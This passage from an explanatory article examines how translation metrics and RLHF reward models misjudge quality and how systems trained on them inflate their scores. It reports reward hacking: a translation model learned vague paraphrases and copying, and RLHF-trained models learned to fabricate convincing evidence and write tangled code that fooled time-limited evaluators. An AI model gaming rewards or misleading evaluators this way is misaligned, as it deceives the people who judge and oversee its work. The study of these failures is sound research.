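The choice of β doesn't always matter. Shayegh and Kazemi compared several versions of MetricX and xCOMET as β changed. The metrics' ranking stayed much the same for English into German in 2024, but it changed repeatedly for Chinese into English in 2023, even though the reweighting never lost more than the equivalent of one system out of 15. Shayegh and Kazemi picked these two sets to illustrate the two outcomes, so the comparison doesn't show which is more common.

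Removing a single system can change how metrics rank. In the least stable set, Chinese into English from 2021, researchers dropped one system at a time and ranked the metrics again. Two such rankings disagreed on about one pair of metrics in six. Holding β constant didn't make the rankings more stable, so other features of the mix of systems must matter too, but the researchers don't know which.

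Any benchmark that ranks judges by their agreement with people, including benchmarks for reward models, gives a ranking that depends on its mix of outputs. If all the answers are equally well written and differ only in correctness, overrating polish doesn't lower a judge's score. That judge could score highly and still prefer a polished wrong answer to a clumsy right one.

### Measuring a metric by the work it saves

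Besides checking a metric's agreement with people, evaluators can ask how much human work it saves, a standard proposed in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026). In this method, the metric scores all the translations and people score a sample. The evaluator uses the sample to measure how far the metric's score gap between two systems differs from the human one, then uses that difference to correct the metric's result on the rest.

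A metric can reduce the human annotation needed to compare two systems. The saving depends on how strongly the metric's score differences between the systems correlate with the human score differences across segments. When translations far outnumber human scores, the share of annotation saved is roughly the square of that correlation, so a correlation of .6 saves about 36% of the work. A correlation of −.6 saves just as much, because an evaluator who knows that a metric is reliably wrong can still learn from it.

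By this standard, a metric's consistent lean towards adequacy or fluency does less harm, because the human sample corrects for it. But the human scores still give each quality some weight. If the evaluator uses MQM totals, the balance between the two depends on MQM and the chosen systems.

### Why an adequacy lean doesn't prevent fluent errors

The metrics' lean toward adequacy is compatible with their failures on CoDrift, where they gave high scores to translations that drifted into fluent but irrelevant text. A ranking of systems depends on averages, so a metric can miss a rare kind of error without changing the order. Suppose one system makes 100 ordinary mistranslations in 1,000 segments and another makes 150, and each also drifts off topic ten times. A metric that catches all the ordinary errors and none of the drifting will rank the systems correctly. It will also give high scores to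 all 20 drifting translations, so its scores won't help a person who has to rely on one of them.

In the same data, adequacy and fluency agree on about seven pairs in ten. FluencyX ordered 84% of those pairs correctly without seeing the source. Only the pairs where adequacy and fluency disagree showed that it was measuring fluency.

A metric can also favour adequate systems without comparing their output with the source. In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) took good translations and replaced either the source or the reference with one from an unrelated example. For German into English, COMET's average score fell from .890 to .846 with the wrong source, but to .428 with the wrong reference. Across all their language pairs, the wrong reference changed the score more than ten times as much as the wrong source did.

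COMET therefore scores meaning mostly by agreement with the reference. This is reasonable when the reference is good, because it expresses the meaning in the same language as the output, which makes comparison easier. But if the reference mistakenly says "We do speak Italian", the correct translation is likely to get a lower score, and the Italian source will do little to raise it.

CometKiwi scores translations against the source, without a reference, but it can give a high score to a literal translation that is not faithful. In *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested metrics on 1,444 English translations of Chinese social media posts. In one post, the writer asks how much something cost, using the word for "metre" as slang for money. A literal translation turned this into a question about how many metres the person bought, and its xCOMET score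 was .880.

| Judge | Average for error-free translations | Average for severely wrong translations |
|---|---|---|
| People (0 to 3) | 2.326 | 0.287 |
| CometKiwi | .532 | .569 |
| xCOMET | .568 | .743 |

Both metrics scored the severely wrong translations higher on average. Qiu and colleagues explain that the worst errors in these posts usually come from translating word for word, which keeps the output close to the source. The posts are full of slang and coded expressions, so the reversal may not occur in ordinary text. Still, it shows that a metric can respond strongly to the source and score a translation with the wrong meaning too high. Fluent prose has little to do with the error in this case.

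Other errors are visible only when sentences are read together. For *MetaDocEval*, Dahan, Bawden and Yvon (2026) made small changes to translated documents that were meant to leave each sentence acceptable by itself. In one French example, Tony Blair, Jacques Chirac and Gerhard Schröder meet in Berlin, and the next sentence, which is correct French by itself, refers to them as "elles", the pronoun for a group of women.

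None of the eight metrics tested reliably detected such problems, and access to a reference sometimes made detection worse. Scoring about three sentences at a time worked best, because a single sentence leaves out the context that exposes the error, and one wrong word has little effect on the score of a long passage.

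## What happens when translation systems are trained to please a metric?

When developers use a metric to build a translation system, and not only to score finished translations, the metric's mistakes can end up in the translations. Using metrics this way is now common. Thirty-six teams entered WMT's main translation task in 2025, and Kocmi and colleagues report that 15 of the entries used elaborate methods to filter training data, such as scoring it with CometKiwi or an LLM judge. Eleven teams chose their outputs by minimum Bayes risk decoding, which compares candidate translations with one another, and nine mentioned using quality estimation separately.

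### From score to system

Filtering the training data is the least direct method. Developers score millions of existing translations with a quality estimation model and train their system only on the highest-scoring ones. WMT's organisers made this easy in 2025 by publishing CometKiwi scores for most of the recommended training data. They also used a larger version of CometKiwi to help rank the finished systems automatically.

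In quality estimation (QE) reranking, the system generates several translations of a sentence, perhaps 20, and a QE model scores each one against the source. The user gets the translation with the highest score.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding also starts from a set of candidates, but it can use a metric that needs a reference. No reference exists yet, so each candidate serves as a reference for the others:

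best translation = the *h* that maximises (1/*N*) Σ *M*(*h*, *r*)

Here *N* is the number of candidates, and *M*(*h*, *r*) is the metric's score for candidate *h* when candidate *r* is the reference. The sum runs over all the candidates. If a system usually translates a sentence correctly, its incorrect candidates should differ from most of the others and get low average scores.

Suppose a system offers three translations of "Non parliamo italiano". The table shows each translation's average score against the other two, first using F1 on shared words alone and then using an invented metric that accounts for negation. The table omits each translation's score against itself, which would add the same amount to every total.

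| Candidate | Word matching | Recognises negation |
|---|---|---|
| "We don't speak Italian" | .71 | .63 |
| "We do not speak Italian" | .78 | .68 |
| "We do speak Italian" | .82 | .35 |

Two of the three candidates are correct, but word matching picks the wrong one, "We do speak Italian", because it scores .75 against the first candidate and .89 against the second, while those two score only .67 against each other. The invented metric scores the two correct versions .96 against each other, and .30 and .40 against the wrong one, so it picks a correct translation.

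Reinforcement learning changes the system itself. The system translates a sentence several times, the metric scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely in future. A popular version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt's score, or reward, with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes translations with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Over many thousands of sentences, the system learns whatever raises the score, whether or not that improves its translations.

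### Why the highest score is too high

A metric's score can be thought of as the translation's true quality plus an error. Choosing the translation with the highest score favours good translations, but also ones whose error raises their score.

Suppose the quality of the candidate translations has a standard deviation of 3 points, the metric's errors have a standard deviation of 4, and the two are independent and normally distributed. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(9 + 16), or 5, and the top scorer of 20 candidates will be about 9.3 points above the average. Only 9/25 of the variance in the scores comes from quality, so the expected improvement in quality is about 3.4 points, and the other 6 are error. Choosing by the metric improves the translation, but the score overstates the gain almost threefold.

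A rare error can do more harm when a metric is used to choose translations than when it is used to rank systems. Suppose one output in 1,000 has a serious mistake that the metric scores above every good translation. Like the rare drifting translations that metrics fail to detect, these outputs would hardly affect an ordinary ranking of systems. But the chance of finding at least one is 2% among 20 candidates and 63% among 1,000, and picking the highest-scoring candidate will select such an output whenever one appears. Reinforcement learning can also make the mistake more common.

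Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used this effect to find a metric's weaknesses. They used COMET to select translations from many candidates, and the selections showed that it was not sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names.

### When related metrics choose and evaluate

In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) use the term "metric interference" for the problem that arises when developers use the same metric, or a related one, both to build a system and to evaluate it. They first measured it in data filtering. From a pool of 10 million translation pairs, they selected 80,000 at random and another 80,000 with each of three quality estimation models, then trained a small language model on each set. For English into Chinese, the highest-scoring model under each of the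 three metrics was the one trained on data selected with that metric. Filtering probably did help, since nearly all the metrics, including BLEU, scored the filtered models above the random one, but the scores couldn't show which filter was best.

MBR decoding caused more disagreement. Pombal and colleagues used Tower-v2, a model from the company Unbabel, to generate 20 candidate translations of each English sentence, and used different metrics to choose among them. The table shows how the scores for Chinese changed from those of the system's ordinary output. BLEURT is another learned metric.

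| Metric used to choose | COMET | BLEURT | xCOMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | +1.16 | −0.34 | +0.68 | −3.48 |
| BLEURT | −0.16 | +1.44 | +0.34 | −4.32 |
| chrF | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.51 | +0.22 |

Scores on each metric rise when that metric is used to choose the translations. By a published rule of thumb, people would agree with a gain of more than one COMET point over 90% of the time, but Pombal and colleagues think that figure is too high here. The fall in chrF doesn't prove that the translations got worse, because good translations with unusual wording also get lower chrF scores.

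Developers often try to avoid the problem by choosing translations with one metric and evaluating them with another. In this table, xCOMET gives high scores to the translations that COMET and BLEURT chose, but those scores are not independent evidence of quality, because learned metrics have similar designs and training data and tend to make similar mistakes. Pombal and colleagues also compared COMET with human scores from WMT's 2024 evaluation, and found that COMET scores were similarly inflated for a system that had used COMET to choose its output.

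That system was a larger Tower-v2, the Unbabel entry that combined strong adequacy with weaker fluency in Flamich and colleagues' plots. Automatic metrics ranked it first in all 11 language pairs, but human evaluators did not. COMET leans somewhat towards adequacy, so using it to choose translations may have reduced fluency to some extent.

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust. It learns to predict COMET's score for a translation from the scores of four other metrics, using translations that were not selected using COMET. It then replaces COMET's inflated scores with its own predictions. The other metrics' scores may be inflated too, but probably less.

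MintAdjust's improvement over COMET was small. On pairs of systems that included Tower-v2, its soft pairwise accuracy was .8278, against .8277 for COMET. When the other system was GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro, MintAdjust scored .685 and COMET .678. Switching to another metric gave worse results, with .652 for MetricX and .648 for xCOMET. One version of MintAdjust reached .866 on all the pairs, but it was the best of 18 that the researchers tried. The method also requires the evaluator to know which metric a system's developers used.

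### First by machine, fourth by people

Shy-hunyuan-MT, an entry built on a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Tencent, is the clearest recent case. Its developers trained it with GRPO, using rewards from the largest version of xCOMET and from an LLM judge that combined the GEMBA prompt with DeepSeek-V3. WMT's 2025 automatic ranking used a smaller version of xCOMET, MetricX, CometKiwi, and the GEMBA prompt with two other language models.

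The entry came first in the automatic ranking for 15 of the 16 language pairs that people also evaluated, but people didn't place it first in any of them. The table gives its position by average human score among all the entries, usually 19 or 20 including the human translations.

| Human position | Language pairs |
|---|---|
| 2nd | English into Chinese, Czech, Korean and Russian |
| 3rd | English into Serbian, Czech into Ukrainian |
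| 4th | English into Italian and Ukrainian |
| 5th | English into Icelandic, Czech into German, Japanese into Chinese |
| 6th | English into Estonian and Maasai |
| 8th | English into Japanese |
| 14th | English into Egyptian Arabic |
| 19th | English into Bhojpuri |

The automatic ranking had also placed the system well down the list for Bhojpuri. Its median position in the other 15 language pairs was fourth. In Italian and Korean, its human scores were not significantly different from those of the top entry. It was the best of the small open models in 10 pairs. It was therefore a good system, although its metric scores overstated its quality.

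Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the rewards may explain the difference between the rankings, but they can't explain all of it. For Maasai, the organisers used only a version of chrF, which was not part of the reward. In Egyptian Arabic, the entry scored 3.2 out of 100, probably because it wrote Modern Standard Arabic, as many systems did. Since nobody evaluated the same model without this training, the results don't show whether the rewards made its translations better or worse.

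Other entries that used metrics had mixed results. In2x, which used MBR decoding, came second for English into Japanese in the automatic ranking but 13th in the human ranking. Algharb, which used both MBR decoding and quality estimation, came fourth for English into Chinese in the automatic ranking and first in the human ranking.

The organisers had expected some inflated scores. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that some developers had optimised for the metrics used in the ranking. Averaging several metrics gave limited protection because learned metrics often produce similar results, and some teams had also used the GEMBA prompt as a reward.

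Their scores for English into Czech show which metrics were most generous:

| Judge | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| xCOMET | .639 | .574 |
| CometKiwi | .658 | .633 |
| MetricX (closer to 0 is better) | −5.5 | −6.2 |
| GPT-4.1 with GEMBA prompt | 89.4 | 91.5 |
| Command A with GEMBA prompt | 83.7 | 83.8 |
| People | 87.1 | 88.7 |

All three learned metrics ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first. The two LLM judges, like people, rated Gemini higher, though one did so by only a tenth of a point.

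The automatic ranking also decided which systems people would evaluate, so a system with an inflated score could take a better system's place in the human evaluation. For Egyptian Arabic, people ranked Command A third, with 74 out of 100, but the automatic ranking had placed it below several systems that people scored below 5.

### Leaving out the tuned systems

To test whether tuned systems were lowering the metrics' measured accuracy, Lavie and colleagues left those systems out and recalculated how well each metric ranked the rest, mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services. COMET-22's soft pairwise accuracy rose from .709 to .770, and MetricX-25-QE's rose by about as much. BLEU's hardly changed. Among the LLM judges, GPT-4.1 fell slightly, from .849 to .840, and DeepSeek-V3 gained only .017. One would expect this pattern if developers had tuned their systems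 on COMET-like metrics.

However, this was not a controlled experiment, because leaving out systems also changes how much the remaining ones differ in adequacy and fluency, which can alter a metric's result by itself. For example, the small language model Command R7B lost .090 as a judge, a bigger change than COMET's. The better evidence is that nearly all the COMET-like metrics moved in the same direction.

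The output-only sentinel had the largest gain, .112. Developers probably didn't tune systems on it, since it was designed to be inadequate, but systems tuned on other metrics seem to have learned a style that the sentinel also scores too highly. If so, some of the inflation comes from the text itself rather than from how well it matches the source. The sentinel has the same kind of encoder as COMET and similar training data, so its high scores for this style could reflect a quirk of these models rather than what people call fluency.

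### What reinforcement learning damages

Reinforcement learning can also damage adequacy. *Translation with Thought* (2026) describes a model trained to reason about difficult passages before translating them. In early tests, the model learned to raise its reward by writing vague paraphrases or copying words from the source. The metric scored these outputs as close in meaning to the source, but the model had stopped translating faithfully.

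To remedy this, the researchers combined BLEU with COMET in the reward, and added a reward for using the required format and a penalty for repetition. BLEU gives low scores to vague paraphrases and to words copied from another language, because both share few phrases with the reference. COMET gives credit to good translations that are worded differently from the reference. The model could exploit the combined reward only through an error that both metrics miss. However, BLEU pulls the model towards the reference's wording, and it can be used only where references exist.

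Tricks that work on one metric may fail on another. Kocmi and colleagues gave the larger CometKiwi the source text in place of a translation to test whether copying would earn a high score. The copied text scored .23, compared with .55 for the human reference, and mixtures of the two scored in between. A system trained on that metric would gain little by copying, but it might find another weakness.

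*Mending the Holes* (2026) deals with languages that have little translated text. Its method, WALAR, needs only source sentences, so the reward has to come from quality estimation instead of BLEU. The researchers add two checks to the reward, one for whether the output is in the right language and one for how well its words match those of the source. Word matching should make it harder to earn a high score by leaving something out or drifting off the subject. It probably wouldn't catch an error like "We do speak Italian", where nearly every word has a counterpart in the source.

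A translation system can eventually learn to exploit the weaknesses of a fixed reward. *RIVAL* (2025) therefore trains the translator and the reward model against each other in repeated rounds, so that the reward model can adapt as the translator learns new ways to exploit it.

Training on a metric can also improve translations. The *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* include a study of Direct Quality Optimization, which uses a quality estimation model as a proxy for human preferences between translations. The trained system improved in all its languages, even those left out of this training, and human evaluation confirmed the gains. Higher metric scores alone would have been weak evidence of better translation, since the training was meant to raise them.

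The damage seems to depend on what the metric overlooks and how hard developers push the system to raise its score. Choosing among 20 ordinary translations limits how strange the result can be, because the system would have written each of them anyway. Reinforcement learning has no such limit unless developers add one.

### Are LLM judges harder to please?

GPT-4.1's steady result in 2025 could mean that a strong LLM judge's scores are hard to inflate, or only that few developers had trained systems to raise them. Pombal and colleagues' tests favour the second explanation, at least for small judges. When they used Prometheus 2, a 7-billion-parameter judge, to choose among translations from Chinese into English, the average score it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET's fell from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF's from 49.8 to 47.0. InstructScore, another LLM-based judge, gave similar results.

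Developers now use much stronger judges in the same way. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each translate a text and then revise it seven times. Gemini compared every pair of versions from the same model, in both orders, because judges sometimes favour whichever translation comes first. Each model's version with the most wins went on to a final comparison.

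They tested possible judges on human-rated translations from WMT's 2025 evaluation, with eight translations of each text. Picking at random would find the best translation about 12.5% of the time.

| Judge | Best of eight, English into Chinese | Best of eight, English into Russian |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 19.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.2% | 36.0% |
| MetricX-24 XXL | 18.2% | 17.5% |
| CometKiwi-22 | 15.2% | 11.0% |

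The language models did much better than the metrics in Russian but only slightly better in Chinese. Their advantage was clearer when Wu and colleagues compared the full rankings, where Gemini's correlation with human judgments was .22 for Chinese and .31 for Russian, and no metric exceeded .09. But some of the 2025 systems had been tuned on metrics like these and not on GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.5 Flash, which made the test harder for the metrics. The test also used other systems' translations, whereas in the actual entry Gemini judged its own, and a style that it overrates could appear in all eight versions.

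LLM judges are also replacing metrics in developers' own evaluations. Kocmi and colleagues, in their report on Cohere's translation model, used GPT-5.6 Sol to score adequacy and fluency separately because xCOMET and MetricX no longer agreed well with human judgments. They also tested the model on texts released after they finished building it. Using new texts prevents a system from scoring well by memorising the test, but it can still score well by learning a style that the judge overrates.

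In *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's Hunyuan team introduced TransRubric, a judge intended both to measure progress and to guide development. Using Gemini 3.6 Flash, it ranked systems in WMT's 2026 data with a soft pairwise accuracy of .920, compared with .862 for COMET-22 and .724 for CometKiwi. The team also used TransRubric to compare their new model with the previous one, and found 43% fewer translations with mistranslated content and 74% fewer with omissions or additions. If TransRubric also guided the new model's development, some of that improvement may reflect a model better fitted to the judge rather than better translations.

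The same report contains a hint that LLM judges favour their own translations. For its translation benchmarks, TransRubric averages the scores of two models, one of which is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. With reasoning switched on, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also ranked first as a translator on that average, scoring 94.1 to the runner-up's 92.1. When GPT-OSS-120B judged with the GEMBA prompt, DeepSeek came fourth. The top four were within 0.6 points of one another on that scale, and GPT-OSS may have biases too, so only human ratings could show which judge was more accurate.

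## Do reward models for AI assistants have the same fault?

Developers often train AI assistants using scores from reward models, much as Tencent trained its translation system using scores from metrics. Reward models learn from people's choices between answers, so the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If people give too much weight to style when they choose, that bias can carry over to the assistant.

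### Learning from choices instead of ratings

COMET's standard version learns to predict a rating. A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a rater has chosen one and rejected the other. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the usual formula, which comes from a 1952 model of preferences by Bradley and Terry:

P(first answer chosen) = e^(*r*₁) / (e^(*r*₁) + e^(*r*₂))

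Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the reward model's scores for the two answers. Training reduces the following penalty, averaged over all the pairs:

log(1 + e^(*r*(rejected) − *r*(chosen)))

If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the model gives the rater's choice a probability of .73, and the penalty is .31. If the scores are reversed, the penalty is 1.31. The penalty depends only on the gap between the scores, so a reward of 2 means nothing by itself, whereas a COMET score stands for a rating. The version of COMET that learns from rankings is more like a reward model, but its penalty drops to zero once the better translation leads by a set margin, while a reward model's penalty keeps shrinking as the gap grows.

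Neither formula includes the rater's reasons for choosing an answer. Suppose raters choose the more polished of two equally accurate answers 70% of the time, but choose an accurate answer over an equally polished wrong one only 65% of the time, because they miss some errors. If the two effects simply add up, a reward model that fits these choices will give polish a bonus of log(.70/.30), or .85, and accuracy a bonus of log(.65/.35), or .62. A polished wrong answer will then outscore a plain correct one by .23, and the model will predict that raters choose it 56% of the time. That prediction may be right, but an assistant trained on these scores gains more from polish than from accuracy.

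The comparison with translation metrics has limits. COMET receives a source and a reference, which both express the meaning the translation should have. A reward model receives only a prompt and an answer. If a user asks for a summary of an article, the reward model can check the summary against the article in the prompt. But if a user asks when a treaty was signed, the prompt doesn't contain the date, so the reward model must have learned it in training. On such questions, it has little more to check the answer against than the sentinel metric that saw only the translation.

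Style can also make an answer more useful. Someone who asks how to repair a tap may be better served by numbered steps than by a paragraph with the same facts, so a reward model that favours the steps isn't making a mistake. The preference becomes a fault when it outweighs an error that matters more to the user than the style does. Testing for this fault therefore requires pairs of answers in which the better-presented one is wrong.

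### What human raters overlook

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowd workers to score 900 texts, most of them written by language models, from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they liked. A second group marked ten types of error in the same texts. They then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misreporting the information in the request lowered it much less.

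Grammar and spelling errors had no measurable effect because they appeared in fewer than 1% of the texts. Fluency in the translator's sense was therefore hardly a factor, even in 2023. Other qualities, such as a confident tone, could mislead a rater.

Hosking and colleagues tested the effect of tone by giving the models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. They checked some of the answers themselves to compare their judgments with those of the crowd workers. The crowd workers tended to miss factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. Complicated language did not have this effect. Assertiveness also correlated with the overall scores at .68, but that correlation can't show whether tone raised the scores or better answers sounded more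 sure.

The crowd workers also had trouble keeping different faults apart. Some of the answers were responses to a different prompt, which made them irrelevant but no less true, yet the workers also marked them down for factual errors. The DARPA evaluators had tried to prevent this kind of halo effect.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied what happens when a model trains on such judgements. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program on their own tests.

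For the questions, the researchers trained the model with two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers. For the programs, the reward depended on whether the code passed the two easiest tests, which imitated how evaluators checked it. The table shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong output and how often their verdicts were wrong overall.

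| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | All verdicts mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. With the task-specific reward, evaluators' judgments were less accurate than random guessing. On the programs, evaluators spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests than before, so they weren't being careless.

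This is reward over-optimisation, and it parallels the inflated scores of translations chosen by COMET. Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Those models gave more correct outputs and misled people far less often, so the damage came from the imperfect reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

The model learned to produce whatever got past the check, and polished writing was only one way to do that. On the questions, it learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue consistently for one answer. But its programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. One of them passed every test that the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

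These results come from 2023 models with about seven billion parameters, and evaluators with more time would presumably have caught more errors. Since then, developers have used language models for much of the rating. These can read a long passage in seconds but have their own biases, including one involving length. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which LLM judges still gave long medical answers high scores when the answers were paired with unrelated questions.

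### Testing reward models for style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of whether style outweighs content. It pairs correct and incorrect answers to the same prompt. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, and each comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the three easy comparisons, both answers have the same style in the three normal ones, and the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style in the three hard ones.

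One prompt concerns Schrödinger's cat. A reward model gave 4.48 to a sentence that correctly called the cat an illustration of quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", which is wrong. The error barely changed the score, much as BLEU gave both Italian candidates the same score. When the wrong sentence continued with a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, its score rose to 4.66, higher than that of the correct sentence.

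The table shows how often some of the reward models preferred the correct answer. The first row is for an invented judge that always picks the more elaborate style and guesses when the styles match.

| Judge | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style only (invented) | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
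| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

Skywork, the best model on average, did worse than chance on the hard comparisons, as Liu and colleagues stress. Chance is a misleading standard there, because a judge that looked only at style would score 0%. A score near 50% means that correctness and style influenced the model's choices about equally. This is still a serious fault, worse than most translation metrics showed on system pairs where adequacy and fluency conflict. The two tests can't be compared exactly, because the translation test averages scores over whole systems, which hides many errors that show up when answers are judged one at a time.

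Skywork did much worse on the hard comparisons in maths (28.4%) and programming (30.7%). These were also the subjects where it was worst overall at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a judge that can't check the content has little except presentation to judge by.

When a reward model scores a long answer above a short one, style is not always the reason. The short chat answers had about 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the detailed ones several hundred. A detailed answer with one planted error may still contain more true and useful statements than a single correct sentence. *RM-Bench* always counts the answer with the error as worse, which is right if the error is in a drug dose but more debatable if it is in a minor detail.

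Public leaderboards have the same difficulty, because their users vote for whichever answer they like. Chatbot Arena's remedy is to estimate the effect of style and subtract it, with length and Markdown as the measured features. In simplified form, it fits all the votes at once to

log-odds of choosing A over B = (strength of A − strength of B) + *w* × (style of A − style of B)

and ranks the models by strength alone. If voters tend to pick longer answers, *w* is positive, and a model no longer gains by being wordy. The correction can't tell why voters like longer answers, though. If some of them are longer because they explain more, it takes away part of the credit for the explanation. It also does nothing about features that nobody measured, such as an assertive tone.

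### Have newer judges closed the gap?

*RewardBench 2* gives each judge four answers to a prompt, usually one good and three bad, so guessing would find the good one 25% of the time. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. The table shows some of the scores from 2025, including the score of the Skywork model that led *RM-Bench* the year before.

| Judge | Average of six areas | Factual accuracy | Maths | Precise instructions |
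|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 84.6 | 77.6 | 66.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 75.5 | 89.8 | 61.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 82.7 | 74.9 | 41.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 69.9 | 62.8 | 42.5 |

The newer Skywork model is the same size as the old one and scores about 15 points higher on both factual accuracy and maths, so reward models have become better at recognising correct answers. Gemini, a general-purpose model used as a judge, did best of the four at maths, perhaps because it can work out the answer itself. But *RewardBench 2* doesn't vary style independently of content, so we can't tell from these gains how highly reward models still score a well-presented error. Its factual labels also come from two language models that had to agree, and people only spot-checked them. If both models made the same mistake, a wrong answer would count as correct.

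A higher score on such a test doesn't guarantee a better assistant. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse assistants. Malik and colleagues found that their new scores correlated with better results when a reward model picked the best of several finished answers. In reinforcement learning, the scores mattered less than whether the reward model and the assistant came from the same model family, and results could drop sharply when they didn't.

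Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) report the most recent *RM-Bench* scores in *RightDiff*. Their eight-billion-parameter judge averaged 76.1%, compared with 72.5% for GPT-4o and 70.1% for the leader two years earlier. They call this the state of the art, but the general-purpose judges in their comparison all date from 2024, and the newer Skywork model is missing. The 76.1% also averages easy, normal and hard comparisons, so the gain may not have come from resisting style. In chat, where style and planted errors conflict most plainly, their judge scored 73.1%, below the 78.6% SOLAR reached in 2024. The scores show that small judges have improved, but not that the best judges of 2026 have stopped overrating style.

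### Judges that favour their own answers

For another kind of bias, there is evidence from much newer models. Ansari and colleagues had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

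If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, that model's bias is 2. Both ranks are for the same answer, so writing well doesn't make a model look more biased. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias persisted when the judges had no list of criteria, and naming the models reduced it only slightly. It was about half as large in simulated consultations with patients.

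Several things could produce this pattern. A judge may overrate a familiar style. Ansari and colleagues cite work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that LLM judges rate text with low perplexity more highly than people do. A model's own sentences are likely to have low perplexity for that model, because it can predict them easily. A judge may also make the same factual errors as the writer. A model that has a drug interaction wrong will repeat the error in its answer and then mark it as correct, and changing the answer's style would not prevent this. The study had no verdicts from doctors, so it can't separate these causes or show which judge was right.

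Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used tasks where a program could check the judges' verdicts. The judges answered yes or no to each item in a rubric, which is a list of separate criteria. For programming problems, each criterion was whether the code would pass a particular test. The researchers measured how often a judge said code would pass a test that it had failed, then divided the rate for the judge's own code by the rate for code from unrelated models.

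GPT-5's ratio was 20, even though 97% of its verdicts were right, because its few mistakes of this kind were heavily concentrated on its own code. Most judges' ratios were between about 1 and 2. On medical conversations with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 was still too generous to itself, but several other judges were harsher on their own answers than on others'. Judges were more biased on criteria about communication than on criteria about accuracy. They were also much more biased when they compared two answers directly than when they checked criteria one by one. This is a drawback of the pairwise format that reward models learn from, though people have found that format easier to use.

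Judges may seem to favour their own answers partly because they can't solve the problem. Such a judge may pick its own wrong answer because it looks right, but it might pick a similar model's wrong answer just as often. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore subtracts the rate at which judges pick the similar model's wrong answer. On a set of maths problems, this removed nearly all of the apparent self-preference on average. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 7 of 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

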